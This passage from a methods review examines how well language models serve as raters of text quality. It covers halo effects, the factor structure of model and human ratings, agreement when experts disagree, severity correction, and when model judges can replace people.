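| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A false fact lowered language models' grammaticality ratings almost as much as spelling mistakes did, while a missing sentence had almost no effect even on informativeness ratings. The researchers asked 40 people which ratings each kind of flaw should affect. When given detailed definitions, people gave the answers the researchers expected 94.4% of the time, so the models' confusion did not come from overlap in the criteria themselves.

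GPT-4 detected damage to the text more often than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping that damage from affecting unrelated ratings. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The ratings showed the same sensitivity to grammar and contradictions when the prompt named no criterion, which suggests that the models applied a default standard of quality to every question.

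These models are now several generations old. In newer ones, a general impression still affects the ratings of separate criteria, though to very different degrees. Sunkavalli measured how strongly the ratings of five criteria correlated after accounting for essay quality and rater severity. The remaining correlation was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. For six cheaper models, asking about each criterion in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

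Human raters also show halo effects. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, of models' ratings of Brazilian essays with people's ratings of English ones, suggested that the models were at least as prone to them as people. When both rated the same English essays on the same qualities, no model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because he added the second comparison after seeing the first result.

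In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests models that judge answers about images, GPT-5 agreed better with people when it judged all the criteria in one reply than when it judged each in a separate call, particularly where the criteria conflicted. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, missed such conflicts. Separate calls also cannot correct a misreading that the model repeats every time, so ratings with low correlations between them could still be wrong.

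### The factor structure of model ratings

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, found that a model separated qualities more than people did. They studied feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments. Three researchers coded 200 pieces of feedback on 16 features, scoring six from 0 to 2 and marking the others as present or absent. The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 100 of these coded pieces, then used it to rate 2,000 pieces.

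Several features were positively correlated in the human ratings, but most pairs had correlations near zero in the model's. A common rule for choosing the number of factors gave four for the human ratings and six for the model's, and Qian and colleagues fitted five to both to compare them. Two kinds of factual error formed a factor in both sets. "Feedback on process" and "feedback on self-regulation" grouped with other teaching qualities in the human ratings but loaded below 0.30 on every factor in the model's. They conclude that people rated the feedback as a whole, with a halo effect, while the model applied the criteria one at a time.

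Other differences between the two sets could produce the same pattern. The human set included feedback from eight models. The larger set included feedback from ten, whose average content-quality scores ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100. When nearly every text gets the top mark, correlations tend towards zero whatever the rater is doing. Each of the 200 pieces also had only one human coder, apart from a small practice set. If one coder was more generous than the others, scores on all the features would seem to rise and fall together.

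Separate ratings may also be inaccurate. Before the extra training, the models' kappa with the human codes for content quality was between −0.02 and 0.08, about chance level. Training raised it to 0.32, while the human coders averaged 0.49 on their practice set. A fair test of the factor structure would need people and the model to rate the same texts.

### When people disagree

The usual evidence that a model can replace human raters is that it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison can be misleading. If two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, a coin toss will always match one of them, so on that question a random rater agrees with people more than they agree with each other. A poor model therefore looks better when people disagree more often.

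They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts had each rated from 1 to 5. Three models rated the same summaries several times. For coherence, each model's runs agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 to 0.83. The agreement between the models' median ratings and the experts' was much lower:

| Summaries | Experts with each other | GPT-4 with experts | Mistral Large 2 with experts | Claude 3 Sonnet with experts |
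|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| All three experts gave the same mark (12%) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Experts agreed least (21%) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Two of the models seem to do better than people on the summaries that divided the experts, but all three do far worse on those where the experts were unanimous. The experts score 1.00 there by definition, because the researchers selected those summaries for that agreement. A fourth expert would not have matched the others perfectly either, so the gap in the second row exaggerates the models' weakness.

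None of the models showed better agreement with the experts on the clear cases, even though these should be the easiest. The rank correlations did improve, from 0.53 to 0.61 for GPT-4. The models therefore seem to rank the clear cases more as the experts do, but use different points on the scale. Mistral hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

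Elangovan and colleagues propose reporting results separately for texts on which human raters agree and texts on which they disagree. They also suggest grouping texts by median human rating and comparing the distribution of human ratings in each group with the model's, so that ordinary differences in taste don't count as errors.

Comparing a model with the average of several people's ratings introduces a further distortion. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, which means that each person's ratings correlate at 0.63 with the quality they both respond to. A model whose ratings correlate with that quality at only 0.50 is a worse rater than either person, but it will correlate at 0.41 with the average of three people. It seems to match human agreement only because the average contains less error than one person's ratings. The model should have to reach 0.52, which is how well a fourth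 person would correlate with the same average.

### When a model can replace people

The strongest evidence for model raters comes from comparing programs. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used a Qwen model and a Gemini model to score 2,070 records of AI agents at work. The two judges' average scores for each version of the agents correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 on three measures, even though one judge gave higher marks. Differences in severity cancel out when the same judge rates every program. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise call model judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Both judges could still favor something that people don't, such as long texts.

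Model ratings, like human ratings, are worse at distinguishing programs of similar quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated that a difference on a scale from 0 to 5 had to be at least 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to exceed the noise. The median improvement that papers reported was 0.28 points.

Models can rate checkable qualities almost as well as people. On Zhu's science answers, the model's total scores correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. On four sets of English essays, the best models in Sunkavalli's study correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second trained rater. On one set, the best model's correlation was higher than the second rater's. Matching the scores themselves is harder. The best model's typical error was smaller than the difference between the two raters on only one of the four sets.

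A sample of human ratings can correct much of a model's severity. When Sunkavalli adjusted each model by its average difference from the human scores on 100 essays, the typical error fell from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model had failed 56% of all the essays despite passing human scores. The adjustment cut this to 10%, but it also passed 16% that should have failed. Such a model is not fit to decide alone which texts to publish.

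A study that wants to replace most of its human raters could therefore have several people and the model rate a random sample of the texts, and set one person's ratings aside as the benchmark. The model should rate the rest only if it matches the other people about as well as that person does, on each quality separately, and ranks the programs in the same order as they do. The sample should include deliberately damaged texts, since a model can pass the comparison on fluency and still miss omissions. The researcher should also fix the model version and the prompt, and repeat the check whenever either changes. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes between versions, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

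The case for replacing human raters with language models is weakest for qualities that consist of readers' reactions. If a person finds a text tedious, that is direct evidence that it bores at least one reader. A model's rating is a prediction of how readers will react, which may be accurate but has to be checked against human ratings. A check on restaurant descriptions does not show that the model's ratings of short stories are accurate.
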